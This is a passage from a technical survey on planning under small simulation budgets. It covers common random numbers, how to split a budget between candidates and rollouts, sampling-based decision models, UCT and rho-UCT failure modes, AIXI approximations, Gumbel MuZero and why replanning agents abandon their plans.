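So far, each option's estimation error has been independent of the others. Smith and Winkler use a small example to show what changes when options share the same error. Two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the chosen option's estimate is too high on average. If the errors are always identical, both estimates are too high or both are too low, and the chosen option's estimate is correct on average.

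People who run simulations produce this correlation deliberately by testing all options against the same simulated chance events, a method called common random numbers. According to *Investigating the effectiveness of Variance Reduction Techniques* (2013), the aim is to make sure that any difference in performance comes from the options and not from the conditions in which they were tested. If the rewards of two options in the same rollout have correlation $\rho$, the difference between their averages has variance

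$$\frac{2s^2(1-\rho)}{n}$$

With $\rho=0.9$, ten rollouts per option rank the options as accurately as a hundred independent ones, and the error rate in the first example falls from 33% to 8%. With a negative $\rho$, sharing increases the error rate.

Yadav, Maliakkal and colleagues (2026), in *Using Common Random Numbers for Simulation-based Planning with Rollouts*, examined when a planner can rely on this method. They imagine that before a rollout starts, the planner draws one outcome for every action in every state at every step. This gives a deterministic copy of the environment, and a policy's return in a randomly drawn copy has the same distribution as its return in an ordinary rollout. There are then three ways to estimate the difference between two policies:

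- The independent estimator runs each policy in its own copy.
- The dependent estimator runs both policies in the same copy.
- The depth-dependent estimator gives each policy its own copy for the first $d$ steps and lets them share one after that.

All three are correct on average, and sharing requires no extra simulation. The program only has to control the seed, the value that starts its random number generator. If the seed is built from the state, the action, the step and the rollout number, two policies that take the same action in the same state at the same step get the same outcome in rollouts with the same number. Adding the policy's name to the seed makes their random draws independent again.

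Sharing rollouts between policies can make the comparison noisier, as Yadav and colleagues show with a two-step environment. The first step leads to one of two states with equal probability. One policy then earns 2 in the first state and 3 in the second, while the other earns 4 in the first and 2 in the second. The second policy is better on average, by 3 to 2.5, but each policy earns more in the state where the other earns less. With one rollout per policy, the variance of the estimated difference is 1.25 if the rollouts are independent and 2.25 if they are shared. A planner would pick the worse policy half the time with a shared rollout and 37.5% of the time with independent ones, if it settles ties with a coin flip.

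The depth-dependent estimator avoids this risk. Yadav and colleagues prove that its variance is never larger than the independent estimator's if the two policies take the same action in every state after step $d$. Before step $d$, the two rollouts' chance events are independent. After step $d$, rollouts in different states still have independent outcomes, while rollouts in the same state take the same actions, meet the same chance events and earn the same rewards from then on. Their returns therefore can't be negatively correlated. The variance is strictly smaller if both policies have some chance of reaching the same state after $d$ steps and the reward from there on is uncertain.

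This condition suits Talvitie's planner, where $d=1$ because all rollouts follow the same policy after the first action. Random shooting is a poor fit because its candidates usually differ right up to the horizon, in which case the depth-dependent estimator would share no random numbers. If the planner shares all of them anyway, the theorem's guarantee does not apply.

Yadav and colleagues tested the estimators on a random environment with seven states, four actions and a horizon of 20 steps. They first had a planner choose among 100 fixed policies that differed only in their first two steps. With the same number of simulations, the depth-dependent method consistently found better policies than the independent one, although both approached the best policy as the number of simulations grew. They then tried UCT, a widely used tree search algorithm. Sharing helped again, most of all with few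 simulations, and the dependent and depth-dependent methods did about equally well. In the two-step environment built to make sharing fail, the dependent method did worse than the others, as predicted.

The next test was a pension fund that invests in risky assets and pays its members an annual income for 20 years. Each year the planner compared 101 possible payouts, from nothing to the entire fund, and assumed that in every later year the fund would pay out 11% of what remained. Market returns and deaths were random. Both methods of sharing random outcomes between options did better than independent rollouts, especially with few simulations, but giving each option its own random outcomes in even the first year seems to have made the results worse. In the board game Ludo, a UCT planner played 5,000 games at each number of simulations against an opponent that moved at random. It won most often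 when it simulated all its options with the same dice rolls and opponent moves. The depth-dependent method had a less convincing effect.

Full sharing was at least as good as the safer method in every test except the artificial one. Yadav and colleagues consider that exception unusual, because a state that is good for one policy is generally good for others too. For example, a rising market helps a pension fund whatever it pays out. The theorem does not explain the results in the two applications, because its proof assumes that random outcomes are independent across states, while the pension and Ludo planners applied the same sequence of market returns or dice rolls to every state. The proof also assumes that the planner tests its options evenly, which UCT does not do.

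Simulating every option with the same random events improves their ranking but doesn't make the individual estimates more accurate. If the simulated market booms, all 101 payouts are overestimated. The planner can still tell which option is best, but it may be badly wrong about how much any of them will pay, and comparing them with an option of known value is no more reliable than before.

### More candidates or more rollouts of each

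How a planner should divide a fixed simulation budget between new candidates and repeated rollouts depends on the noise. If the candidates' true values and the errors are both normally distributed, there is a simple formula for the better division. Drawing $K$ candidates and giving each $n$ independent rollouts yields an average true value of

$$\mu+\tau\,M_K\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{n+s^2/\tau^2}}$$

where $M_K$ is the average maximum of $K$ standard normal variables, the same quantity that measures the optimizer's curse (1.54 for $K=10$). $M_K$ grows with the number of candidates. The square root is the share of the possible gain that survives the noise. For a budget of 100 rollouts, the gain over a randomly chosen candidate, in units of $\tau$, is as follows:

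| Candidates × rollouts of each | Little noise ($s=\tau$) | Much noise ($s=5\tau$) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 1.77 | 0.49 |
| 50 × 2 | 1.84 | 0.61 |
| 25 × 4 | 1.76 | 0.73 |
| 10 × 10 | 1.47 | 0.82 |
| 5 × 20 | 1.13 | 0.78 |

When the noise in one rollout is about as large as the differences between candidates, the planner should test many candidates and rarely simulate any of them more than once. When the noise is five times as large as those differences, about ten rollouts of each candidate are best. The planner loses little if its balance between more candidates and more rollouts of each is slightly off. These numbers would not apply to the corridor, where the candidates' values are far from normally distributed.

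The square root also shows how quickly the benefit of extra rollouts declines. When noise is low, one rollout per candidate gives 71% of the gain that perfect estimates would bring, and ten give 95%. When noise is high, one rollout gives 20%, ten give 53% and a hundred give 89%.

### One sample per decision

If rollouts take time, the best number to run depends on what else the agent could do with that time. People often behave as if they based a decision on only one or a few imagined possibilities, and *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) argues that this can be the best policy for someone who has many decisions to make.

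In the simplest version of the model, the agent chooses between two actions, one of which is right. Given everything the agent knows, the first is right with probability $p$. The agent samples $k$ possible states of the world according to their probabilities and takes the action that is right in most of them, without calculating $p$. It judges both actions in the same sampled states, so it is using common random numbers.

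If $p$ is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1, an odd number of samples $k$ makes the agent right with an average probability of

$$\frac34-\frac{1}{4(k+2)}$$

A random guess is right 50% of the time, a choice based on one sample 67%, on three samples 70% and on five 71%. An agent that knows $p$ exactly is right 75% of the time, so the first sample provides two thirds of the possible improvement. More samples help most when $p$ is around 0.7. If $p$ is close to 0.5, no number of samples improves accuracy much, and if it is close to 0 or 1, one sample is nearly always enough.

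Vul and colleagues assume that the only drawback of drawing a sample is the time it takes. How much that time matters depends on the ratio $R$ between the time it takes to carry out an action and the time it takes to draw a sample. Suppose a right choice earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and an action takes as long as five samples. In the time it takes to draw 100 samples, an agent that draws one sample per decision makes about 17 decisions and earns 5.6 points. An agent that draws three per decision is right more often, but it makes 12.5 decisions on average and earns 5.0 points.

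With these payoffs, Vul and colleagues find that one sample is best when the ratio of action time to sample time is below about 10. If wrong choices carry no penalty, guessing at random is best until an action takes at least twice as long as a sample. They consider a ratio near 10 realistic for psychology experiments, where a trial lasts a few seconds and considering one possibility may take a few tenths of a second, but they say this is speculation.

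The formula above also gives the best number of samples for larger ratios. With symmetric payoffs, it is roughly $\sqrt{R-1}-1$, which is about three samples when an action takes as long as 20 samples, and about 30 when it takes as long as 1,000. A robot that needs a second for each action and a millisecond for each rollout has a ratio of 1,000, and would waste most of its planning time if it based each decision on a single rollout.

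Vul and colleagues also tried agents that stop sampling as soon as the evidence is clear enough. When samples took little time, these agents earned slightly more than agents that took a fixed number, but they used about as many samples on average. With up to 32 options, the best number of samples rose as high as 75 at the shortest sampling times tested. For continuous choices, such as how far to move an arm, it reached about 70, but only when the task was hard enough that a rough guess would fail and easy enough that careful aim helped. In both cases, one sample was still best over a wide range of sampling times.

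If people adjust their effort sensibly, they should use more samples when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues checked this against 25 earlier experiments in which participants repeatedly guessed which of two outcomes would occur. They estimated the number of samples from how consistently people chose the more likely outcome, and found that this number rose with the stakes (a correlation of 0.61 on logarithmic scales). This fits the theory, but the evidence is indirect, since people might choose more consistently for other reasons when more money is involved.

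Some of the model's assumptions favour drawing few samples, and a real planner may not meet others. The model treats all right answers as equally good and all wrong ones as equally bad, so the agent never has to weigh a small likely gain against a large unlikely loss. It also assumes that each sample is an exact and independent draw from the agent's beliefs. Many practical sampling methods produce draws that resemble each other, and may need many steps for one independent draw. An agent that can use the same samples for several decisions should draw more of them, because each one is then more useful.

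### Rollouts through a decision tree

Choosing between two actions with a single consequence is a much simpler problem than planning. *Some and Done?* (Chen, Jensen and Mattar, 2024) extended the model to decisions with consequences over several steps. The agent starts at the root of a tree and picks one of $b$ branches, and chance then determines the rest of the path down to a depth of $d$ steps. Each node on the path gives a normally distributed reward, whose mean varies randomly from node to node. Before choosing, the agent runs rollouts through the tree, divided as equally as possible among the first actions, then takes the action with the highest average.

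Chen and colleagues measured how much of the maximal reward the agent obtained per unit of time. In their main example, where an action takes as long as 20 rollouts, the best number of rollouts was small. Across the tree depths and rollout times they tried, it exceeded ten only when the tree was deep and rollouts were fast relative to actions. The best number grew only roughly in proportion to depth, even though the number of paths grows exponentially with depth.

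The number of rollouts needed to get a given share of the possible gain grows roughly in line with depth, because the noise ratio $s^2/\tau^2$ from the previous formula does too. Each extra level adds about the same amount of variance to the reward of a single rollout. It hardly changes the differences between the first actions, which come mostly from the first few nodes, because every rollout of an action passes through or near them.

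The agent can also save time by stopping its rollouts early. Chen and colleagues gave it a fixed budget of nodes to visit. A budget of 12 nodes, for example, allowed three rollouts of four steps or twelve of one step. With small budgets, shallow rollouts did better because they gave the agent more information about the early nodes. These matter most because the agent is much more likely to pass through them than through any particular node near the bottom. With larger budgets, deeper rollouts did better because the agent already knew enough about the early nodes. The more branches the tree had, the larger the budget had to be before deep rollouts did better.

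A planner with shallow rollouts can look impatient even if it values distant rewards as much as immediate ones. It ignores distant rewards because it lacks the compute to simulate them well. Shallow rollouts are dangerous if something important always happens late, as with the short-sighted collision-avoidance planner.

In a related experiment, Chen and colleagues studied the effect of a faulty model instead of sampling noise. They put a penalty of 10 on one path, followed by a reward of 15 further down. The real environment was deterministic and the agent could control its route, so accepting the penalty was worthwhile. But the agent's model included a small probability of going astray at each step. If the agent has to make three more moves after the penalty and expects each to fail 10% of the time, it values the later reward at 10.9, just enough to outweigh the penalty. At 15% it values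 the reward at only 9.2 and refuses the path. More rollouts would not correct this mistake, because the error is in the model. Psychologists have explained similar behaviour in people as pruning, a habit of no longer considering a path once it leads to a large loss. Chen and colleagues show that an agent without this habit can behave the same way, although they concede that their model does not explain all of the experimental findings.

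### When a handful of rollouts is not enough

The result depends heavily on how rewards are distributed across the tree. In the trees described so far, paths that share their early nodes also share much of their reward. Chen and colleagues also tested trees in which each endpoint had an independent reward. In these trees, the agent needed far more rollouts, and its reward per unit of time fell sharply as the trees became deeper or gained more branches.

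Suppose each first action leads to one of $L$ endpoints with equal probability, and the endpoints' rewards vary independently with standard deviation 1. The value of an action is the average of its $L$ endpoints, so the values of different actions differ by only about $1/\sqrt L$, while a single rollout varies by about 1. The noise ratio is then roughly $L$. With two branches per step and a depth of six, each action has 32 endpoints, and one rollout per action secures only 17% of the possible gain. Securing 71% takes 32 rollouts per action, and each extra step of depth doubles the number needed for the same share. The actions' values also become more alike as depth increases, which leaves less to gain from choosing well, so an agent whose rollouts count against its reward eventually does better to guess.

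Chen and colleagues' agent also controls nothing after its first action. They give the example of investing in the stock market, where the investor picks a stock but does not control what happens to it afterwards. The problem is harder for an agent that can make further choices. As it learns about later steps, it should change its plans for them, which changes the value of the first action and makes its earlier rollouts out of date. Chen and colleagues expect such an agent to need more rollouts, though not necessarily an impractical number if rewards are correlated.

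Coverage error also returns when the agent controls later steps. Neither model includes this error, because in both *One and Done?* and *Some and Done?* the agent compares all its first actions, so it can misjudge the best one but never overlook it. More rollouts of the same candidates would not help the corridor agent, because repeating a losing candidate only confirms that it loses.

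## Tree search with a small simulation budget

A random-shooting planner chooses all its candidates before it has simulated any of them. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) instead uses the results of earlier simulations to decide what to simulate next. It stores these results in a tree whose root is the current state and whose branches are actions. It spends most of its simulations on the branches that have done well so far. With a small budget, the early results are few and noisy, so the search may neglect the best action because its first simulations happened to turn out badly.

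### How UCT works

Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced the UCT algorithm in 2006. James, Konidaris and Rosman (2017), in *An Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, divide each simulation into four phases:

1. Selection: the search starts at the root and follows the tree downwards, choosing an action at each node by a formula, until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. Expansion: it adds a new node there.
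3. Rollout: it simulates further actions from the new node, usually random ones, until the game ends or the horizon is reached.
4. Backup: it goes back up the path, updates the average reward of every node on it and adds one to each node's visit count.

When the budget runs out, the agent takes either the root action with the highest average or the one with the most visits. According to James and colleagues, it makes little difference which.

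The selection formula balances two aims: to simulate good actions and to find out which actions are good. At a node $h$ with $m$ steps left to the horizon, the search picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)}+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln T(h)}{T(ha)}}$$

$\hat V(ha)$ is the average return of the simulations that took action $a$ at this node. Dividing it by $m(\beta-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the lowest and highest rewards possible in one step, puts all averages on a scale of width 1. The other term is an exploration bonus. $T(h)$ is the number of visits to the node and $T(ha)$ is the number of times the search took action $a$ there, so the bonus is large for an action with few visits and shrinks each time the search tries it. An untried action has an infinite bonus, so the search tries every action at a node once before it repeats any. The constant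 $C$, often set to $\sqrt2$, sets the weight of the bonus.

Suppose the search has visited a node 100 times. It took action A 80 times, with an average of 0.6, and action B 20 times, with an average of 0.4. With $C=\sqrt2$, the scores are 0.94 for A and 1.08 for B, so the search tries B next even though B has the lower average. If B's average stays at 0.4, the search tries it 12 times in a row before returning to A.

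The node's average is 0.56, lower than the 0.6 of its best action, because it also includes the simulations of B. UCT therefore tends to underrate a position while it is still exploring its moves. An expectimax planner with noisy estimates tends to overrate positions instead.

### ρUCT, the version for AIXI

UCT assumes that the planner knows the state. Veness and colleagues adapted it to agents that know only their history, and called the result ρUCT. Its tree alternates between decision nodes, where the search picks an action by the formula above, and chance nodes, where it draws one percept at random from the model. The two kinds of node correspond to the "max" and "sum" in expectimax, respectively. The tree contains only percepts drawn in a simulation, so it stays much smaller than the full expectimax tree.

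The search adds each simulated percept to the history and uses the longer history to predict the next percept. The simulated agent therefore learns during the simulation, and the planner can discover that a detour to gather information is worthwhile.

The program can also keep part of the tree between decisions. After the agent acts and receives a percept, the nodes below that action and percept are still valid, so the next search can start from them. Unlike the corridor agent, an agent that does this keeps some of its earlier planning, though it may be little. If 600 simulations spread evenly over five actions and ten percepts, only 12 of them pass through the part it keeps.

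### Why stronger rollouts can hurt

Random rollouts usually underestimate an action's value, because poor moves follow it in the simulations. James and colleagues point out that this doesn't matter as long as random play ranks the actions correctly. Their example is a chain of states numbered from 0 to $N$, where an agent can move left or right and loses a point per step until it reaches state $N$. With $N=10$, an agent that heads straight for the goal from state 5 loses 5 points, while one that moves randomly loses 80 on average. But a random walk loses an average of 68 points from state 6 and 90 from state 4, so the planner still correctly moves right.

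In the corridor, random rollouts rank the two first moves in the wrong order. Suppose each small reward is worth 1 and the prize is worth 10. If the agent acts well afterwards, advancing at the start is worth 10 and collecting is worth 6. Random rollouts average 2.8 after advancing and 3.5 after collecting, because only one in 32 of the rollouts that begin with an advance reaches the prize. A planner that compares these averages makes the wrong choice more often as it runs more rollouts. Random shooting with 44 candidates does better because it keeps the best rollout instead of averaging, and it finds the prize half the time.

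James and colleagues attribute the difference to smoothness. A problem is smooth if similar states have similar values, in which case random play near a good state also tends to go well. In randomly generated grid worlds, random play identified the best action in fewer states as the worlds became less smooth. They also tested UCT on finding the highest point of a curve. One half of the curve was fairly smooth and rose to 0.85, while the other reached 1 but varied wildly. After 50,000 simulations, UCT's answers averaged only 0.67. James and colleagues suggest that UCT used too many simulations on the smooth half and switched to the other half too late to find a peak there.

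Researchers working on Go found that making rollouts follow sensible moves sometimes made the program weaker. James and colleagues tested the effect on artificial games with five moves per turn and five turns, allowing UCT only 30 simulations per move. They varied which move the rollouts favoured and how strongly. UCT did best when the rollouts strongly favoured the best move. It did worst, and worse than with random rollouts, when they strongly favoured a wrong one. A weak preference gave about the same results as random rollouts.

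The rollout policy can be compared to a prior belief in statistics. A confident prior reduces the evidence needed if it is right, but takes a lot of evidence to correct if it is wrong. In the corridor, if the rollouts advance with probability $u$ at each step, they rank the actions correctly only when the prize is worth more than $1/u^5$ small rewards. This threshold is 32 for random rollouts, about 3 for rollouts that advance 80% of the time, and 3,125 for rollouts that advance 20% of the time.

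Random rollouts are not always safer. In very large problems, they sample so few of the possible futures that their averages carry almost no information. In a longer, ten-turn artificial game, rollouts that chose the best move 60% of the time beat random ones at every budget James and colleagues tried.

### What the guarantees are worth

The tree can correct a misleading rollout policy. As the tree grows, the search replaces random moves with moves it has selected. UCT's estimates converge to the true expectimax values as the number of simulations grows without limit, and Veness and colleagues extend this result to ρUCT. In the limit, the chance of picking a worse action goes to zero whatever the rollout policy, but the theorem doesn't establish how good the choice is after a few hundred simulations.

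Kearns, Mansour and Ng proved that sparse sampling can get within a chosen distance of the best value with a finite amount of computation. Sparse sampling is the variant of expectimax that draws only $n$ random outcomes for each action. The required $n$ grows with the horizon and the accuracy wanted, but not with the number of states. The total number of simulated outcomes still grows exponentially with the horizon. With five actions, ten outcomes per action and a horizon of six steps, the search simulates about 16 billion outcomes. Even with one outcome per action, it simulates 15,625.

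UCT usually needs far fewer simulations because it ignores most of the tree, but in the worst case it can need far more. Coquelin and Munos constructed a tree in which one long path leads to the highest reward. The agent can leave the path at any step for a smaller reward, which shrinks with each step. Like the corridor, the path therefore looks worse and worse until the end.

UCT does so badly there because of the logarithm in its selection formula. A branch that looks clearly worse than its neighbour gets visits roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the total, so a million simulations give it about 14 visits, leaving out constants. If the right move inside that branch also looks worse than its neighbour, it gets about the logarithm of 14, or between two and three visits. Each further step takes another logarithm, so the number of simulations UCT needs to find the reward can grow as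 a tower of exponentials almost as high as the tree is deep.

Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman described a more common difficulty, the search trap, which is a move that looks good but allows the opponent a forced win, often through a single precise reply. Suppose a move leaves the opponent with 30 replies, of which 29 lose immediately and one wins immediately. After the search has tried each reply once, the move appears to win 97% of the time, though its true value is zero. The search will eventually concentrate on the winning reply, but with $C=\sqrt2$ it takes roughly 335 visits to the position before the move's estimated value falls below 0.6, the value of a safe alternative. A search that compared every reply and assumed the opponent would pick the best would need only 30 visits.

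UCT takes much longer to detect a trap if the opponent needs several precise moves in a row to exploit it. James and colleagues cite Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman's conclusion that UCT is unsuited to problems with many such traps. An agent with a small simulation budget is particularly likely to fall into one, and an observer who sees only the losing move might take it for recklessness.

### AIXI with 600 simulations

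Aslanides and colleagues replaced AIXI's exact planning with the tree search ρUCT. Their agents searched a maze of ten by ten tiles for a dispenser that gave 100 points with a probability of 0.75 per step. An agent lost 1 point for each step onto an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall. It could move in four directions or stand still, and saw only whether the four neighbouring tiles were walls. In most experiments it ran 600 simulations before each action, looking six steps ahead. The researchers averaged the results for each setting over 50 runs.

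A budget of 600 simulations is small for this maze, because five actions give 15,625 sequences of six steps and the agent can try at most 4% of them. According to Aslanides and colleagues, ρUCT also wastes many simulations on plans that go round in circles, because it treats the model as a black box and does not detect when it has returned to the same place.

The selection formula also spreads the simulations widely. Rewards range from −10 to 100, so over six steps a difference of 100 points is only 0.15 on the formula's scale. Assuming $C=\sqrt2$ and accurate averages, an action that is better than the other four by that much gets about 245 of the 600 simulations, and each of the others gets about 89.

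Aslanides and colleagues remark that only short horizons are feasible in practice, which results in short-sighted agents with poor and "highly stochastic" policies. A short horizon and a small number of simulations can both make behaviour look random, but for different reasons. If an agent plans six steps ahead and expects no reward within them, every path that avoids the walls loses 6 points, and the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. An exhaustive planner with the same horizon would find the same tie, so more simulations would not help. If the agent knows the dispenser is three steps away, the horizon is long enough, and any remaining inconsistency comes from sampling.

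The horizon had clear effects in the experiments. AIXI did worse when the dispenser always gave a reward than when it gave one only 75% of the time, although the reliable dispenser should be easier to find. Aslanides and colleagues explain that a reliable dispenser lets the agent rule out places faster, so few possible locations soon remain, and these may be more than six steps away.

The experiments also included an agent based on Thompson sampling, which picks one possible environment at random according to its beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the real one. The agent often picked an environment where the dispenser was beyond its planning horizon, and then could do nothing useful. It came closer to AIXI's performance when both agents had a horizon of ten steps and 100 milliseconds per action. This changed both the horizon and the number of simulations, so the result does not separate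 their effects. None of the experiments varied the number of simulations alone, so they do not show how much of the randomness a larger budget would remove.

### When the search cannot try every action

A full-sized Go board has 362 possible moves, so UCT would use 362 simulations just to try each one once. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, avoids this with a neural network. The network's move probabilities guide the search towards plausible moves, and its estimates of the value of new positions replace the rollouts. During training, AlphaZero plays against itself and adjusts the network's probability for each move towards that move's share of the search's visits. MuZero works the same way but also learns its own model of the game.

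This training only works if the search chooses better actions than the network does alone. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example of how it can fail. Three actions have values of 0, 0 and 1, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Choosing actions with these probabilities yields 0.2 on average. A search with two simulations that tries the two most probable actions misses the third and yields 0. If the network then learns from this search, the best action becomes even less probable. AlphaZero adds random noise to the probabilities so that it sometimes tries other actions, but this does not guarantee an improvement either, because the noise can lead to a worse choice when the network was already right.

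Danihelka and colleagues' repair, used in Gumbel AlphaZero and Gumbel MuZero, starts by drawing actions at random without repeats. For each action, the program adds a random number $g(a)$ from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of the network's probability $\pi(a)$. The action with the highest sum is an ordinary random draw from the network's probabilities, and the $n$ highest sums give $n$ different actions. The search evaluates these and picks the one with the highest

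$$g(a)+\ln\pi(a)+\sigma(q(a))$$

where $q(a)$ is the action's value and $\sigma$ is any function that increases with it. The numbers $g(a)$ are the same as before.

On average, this method cannot do worse than the network, because the action with the highest sum before the search is a random draw from the network's policy and is always among the candidates. The program switches to another candidate only if that one has a higher value. In the example with three actions, two draws without repeats include the good action 49% of the time, compared with 36% for two draws that allow repeats. If $\sigma$ gives enough weight to value, the agent therefore earns 0.49 on average instead of 0.2.

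The proof requires correct action values. If each estimate is off by at most $\varepsilon$, the program can switch to an action that is worse than the network's choice, but by no more than $2\varepsilon$. With larger errors, a search can make a good network worse.

Gumbel MuZero reduces estimation errors by dividing its simulations through sequential halving. With 200 simulations and 16 actions, it runs four rounds of about 50 simulations. It tests all 16 actions about three times each, drops the worse half, tests the remaining eight about six more times each, and continues until the last two actions have had about 46 simulations each in total. An even division would give every action only 12 or 13. UCT's selection formula avoids trying bad actions too often because it comes from problems in which every trial earns a real reward. At the root of a search tree, only the final choice matters,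 since simulating a bad action uses computation but loses no real reward.

Gumbel MuZero also trains its network on values instead of visit counts. Actions that the search did not visit get the average value of the network's policy, so the training neither favours nor penalises them directly. Suppose the search in the example visited only the two worthless actions. Their value of 0 is below the average of 0.2, so their probabilities fall, and with $\sigma(q)=5q$ the unvisited good action's probability rises from 20% to 40%. Training on visit counts would have reduced it to zero. In practice, the program also has to estimate the average.

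### Learning from two simulations

Danihelka and colleagues trained both versions of MuZero with different budgets. In Go on a 9×9 board, the original MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with only two. The researchers used these budgets only for training, and gave every program 800 simulations per move when they measured playing strength. The Atari game Ms. Pacman is a better test of acting on a small budget, because its scores came from the training games. In that game, the original failed with four or fewer simulations, and Gumbel MuZero again learned with two. With 400 simulations per move in chess and full-sized Go, Gumbel MuZero did at least as well as the original, but its main advantage was at small budgets.

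These agents use networks trained on many millions of moves, so each two-simulation search only has to improve slightly on what the networks have already learned. An untrained planner with two random rollouts would have no comparable source of good candidate moves or value estimates.

Later programs combine the method with models of chance events. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle*, used one to play a game in which the player fits random blocks into a grid. They note that an earlier program of this kind had succeeded at 2048, where new tiles appear at random. In the standard block puzzle, where the player chooses among three blocks, their agent averaged 6,544 of a possible 6,750 points. It averaged 4,126 with a choice of two blocks and 39 with only one. Wang and colleagues say that the method plays well on small budgets, but they do not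 report how many simulations their agent used.

Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, change how the search uses its value estimates. Gumbel MuZero trusts values more as the number of simulations grows, but it judges this by the most visited action at a node and applies the same degree of trust to all the others. An action with one visit thus counts as if its value were as reliable as that of an action with 20. Oren and colleagues give each action its own weight:

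$$\pi'(a)\;\propto\;\pi(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2(a)}\,\hat A(a)\right)$$

$\hat A(a)$ is how much better the action looks than the policy's average, $\sigma^2(a)$ is the variance of the error in that estimate, $\tau^2$ is the usual variance of the true differences, and $\beta$ controls how close the new policy $\pi'$ stays to the old one. The fraction shrinks the estimate in the same way that Smith and Winkler recommend to counter the optimizer's curse. If the error variance of one simulation equals $\tau^2$, an estimate from one visit is multiplied by 0.5 and an estimate from 20 visits by 0.95.

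In small-board Go, after equal training, this change made Gumbel AlphaZero stronger by 108 Elo points, which means winning about 65% of games against the original. When part of the network was added to estimate the value of each action separately, the advantage was 277 points, or about 83% of games. The same addition made the original program weaker, perhaps because it could not allow for errors in these estimates. With the networks fixed, the new search was also the strongest at every search budget tested, in both small-board Go and chess.

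Oren and colleagues acknowledge that "optimal" in their title depends on how the problem is stated. They assume that errors in the value estimates are independent across actions, follow a bell curve and average zero. A search trap breaks the last assumption, because the estimate stays too high through hundreds of visits. As before, the new policy is always better according to the estimated values, but this guarantees a real improvement only if those values are correct.

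### When shallow search is enough

A search may not need to look far ahead if its network judges positions well. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues tested this by removing or restricting parts of MuZero's search in eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, small-board Go and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. They scored each version on a scale from 0% for an untrained network to 100% for the complete program. With no search during testing, the median score was 47% for a version that looked only one step ahead during training and 90% for a version trained with full search. Planning therefore helped mostly by improving the network during training. Search during testing made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, a task about swinging up a jointed pendulum.

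Search depth during training made little difference in most tasks. Even in Go and Sokoban, agents that looked two steps ahead learned reasonably well. It was also usually enough to apply the selection formula at the root and sample all later actions from the network's probabilities. Only Go benefited from applying the formula deeper in the tree.

The number of simulations had a stronger effect. More simulations during training generally helped, though in many tasks too many made the results worse. When Hamrick and colleagues gave trained agents 625 simulations per action, far more than in training, the median score fell by about five percentage points. They suggest that errors in the learned model add up as the search goes deeper. Replacing the model with an exact simulator improved the score by only about two points in the typical task.

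Their results come from mostly deterministic tasks with a single goal, and they depend on networks that already estimate the value of positions well. In the corridor, an agent with the correct value for every position would need only one step of lookahead, while a planner with random rollouts needs all six.

Hamrick and colleagues also replaced tree search with breadth-first search, which ignores the network's probabilities and tries every action at one level before going deeper. Five simulations are enough for it to evaluate each of Sokoban's five actions once. This removes coverage error at the first step, but an agent that then took the action with the highest estimated value did much worse than one that followed the network without searching. They think this is because the value estimates are least accurate for actions that the network rarely takes. Tree search had avoided those actions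 because the network gave them low probabilities, but breadth-first search tried them all, so errors in their estimated values could affect the agent's choice.

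## Why a replanning agent abandons its plans

A planner that draws new candidates before every action has to find its plan again each time. In the corridor, the agent can therefore set out for the prize, fail to find the winning sequence a second time, and go back to collecting small rewards, even though neither the corridor nor the agent's objective has changed.

### Setting out and turning back

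Suppose the agent draws ten candidates before each action. With every advance, a candidate needs fewer correct actions to win, so the chance of finding a winner rises:

| Advances still needed | Chance that one candidate wins | Chance that at least one of ten wins |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1/64 | 15% |
| 5 | 1/32 | 27% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 48% |
| 3 | 1/8 | 74% |
| 2 | 1/4 | 94% |
| 1 | 1/2 | 99.9% |

To reach the prize, the agent has to find a winning sequence at each of the six steps. After it takes the first step, its probability of finishing is 0.27 × 0.48 × 0.74 × 0.94 × 0.999, or about 9%. If each decision at the start of the corridor counts as an attempt, only 1.3% of attempts succeed. An agent that kept the first winning sequence it found would succeed in 15% of attempts.

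Of the attempts the agent begins, 73% end after one step, 14% after two and 4% later, so an observer mostly sees it step into the corridor and straight back out.

These false starts reduce the agent's reward. Suppose a small reward is worth 1, the prize is worth 10 and the agent returns to the start after winning it. An exhaustive planner earns 1.67 per step and an agent that keeps its plans earns 1.34. The replanning agent earns 0.91, less than the 1.00 it would get by never setting out. Its attempts would improve on that 1.00 only if the prize were worth at least 19 small rewards.

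A larger simulation budget does not reduce the number of broken-off attempts at first:

| Candidates per step | Sets out | Finishes, once begun | Sets out but turns back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15% | 9% | 13% |
| 25 | 33% | 42% | 19% |
| 44 | 50% | 71% | 15% |
| 100 | 79% | 96% | 3% |
| 200 | 96% | 99.8% | 0.2% |

The agent turns back most often when it considers about 25 candidates. With very few, it seldom finds a plan worth starting. With many, it usually finds the same plan again each time it replans, so it seldom turns back. Increasing the number of candidates can therefore make an agent look more erratic even though it wins more prizes.

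Estimation errors have the same effect even when the planner overlooks nothing. If two plans differ in true value by 0.2 and rollout returns have a standard deviation of 1, a planner that runs ten rollouts per plan picks the better one 67% of the time. If it compares them with new rollouts at each of six successive steps, it picks the better one every time in only 9% of cases.

### Time consistency

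An agent can also abandon its plans because its preferences change with time. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, study agents that give different weights to rewards at different times. Let $d_t^k$ be the weight that an agent at time $k$ gives to a reward at time $t$. At time $k$, the agent chooses the policy with the highest expected value of

$$\sum_{t\ge k} d_t^k\, r_t$$

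The weights are time-consistent if, in every environment and after every history, the policy that was best by the earlier weights still prescribes the same action by the later ones. Lattimore and Hutter prove that this holds exactly when

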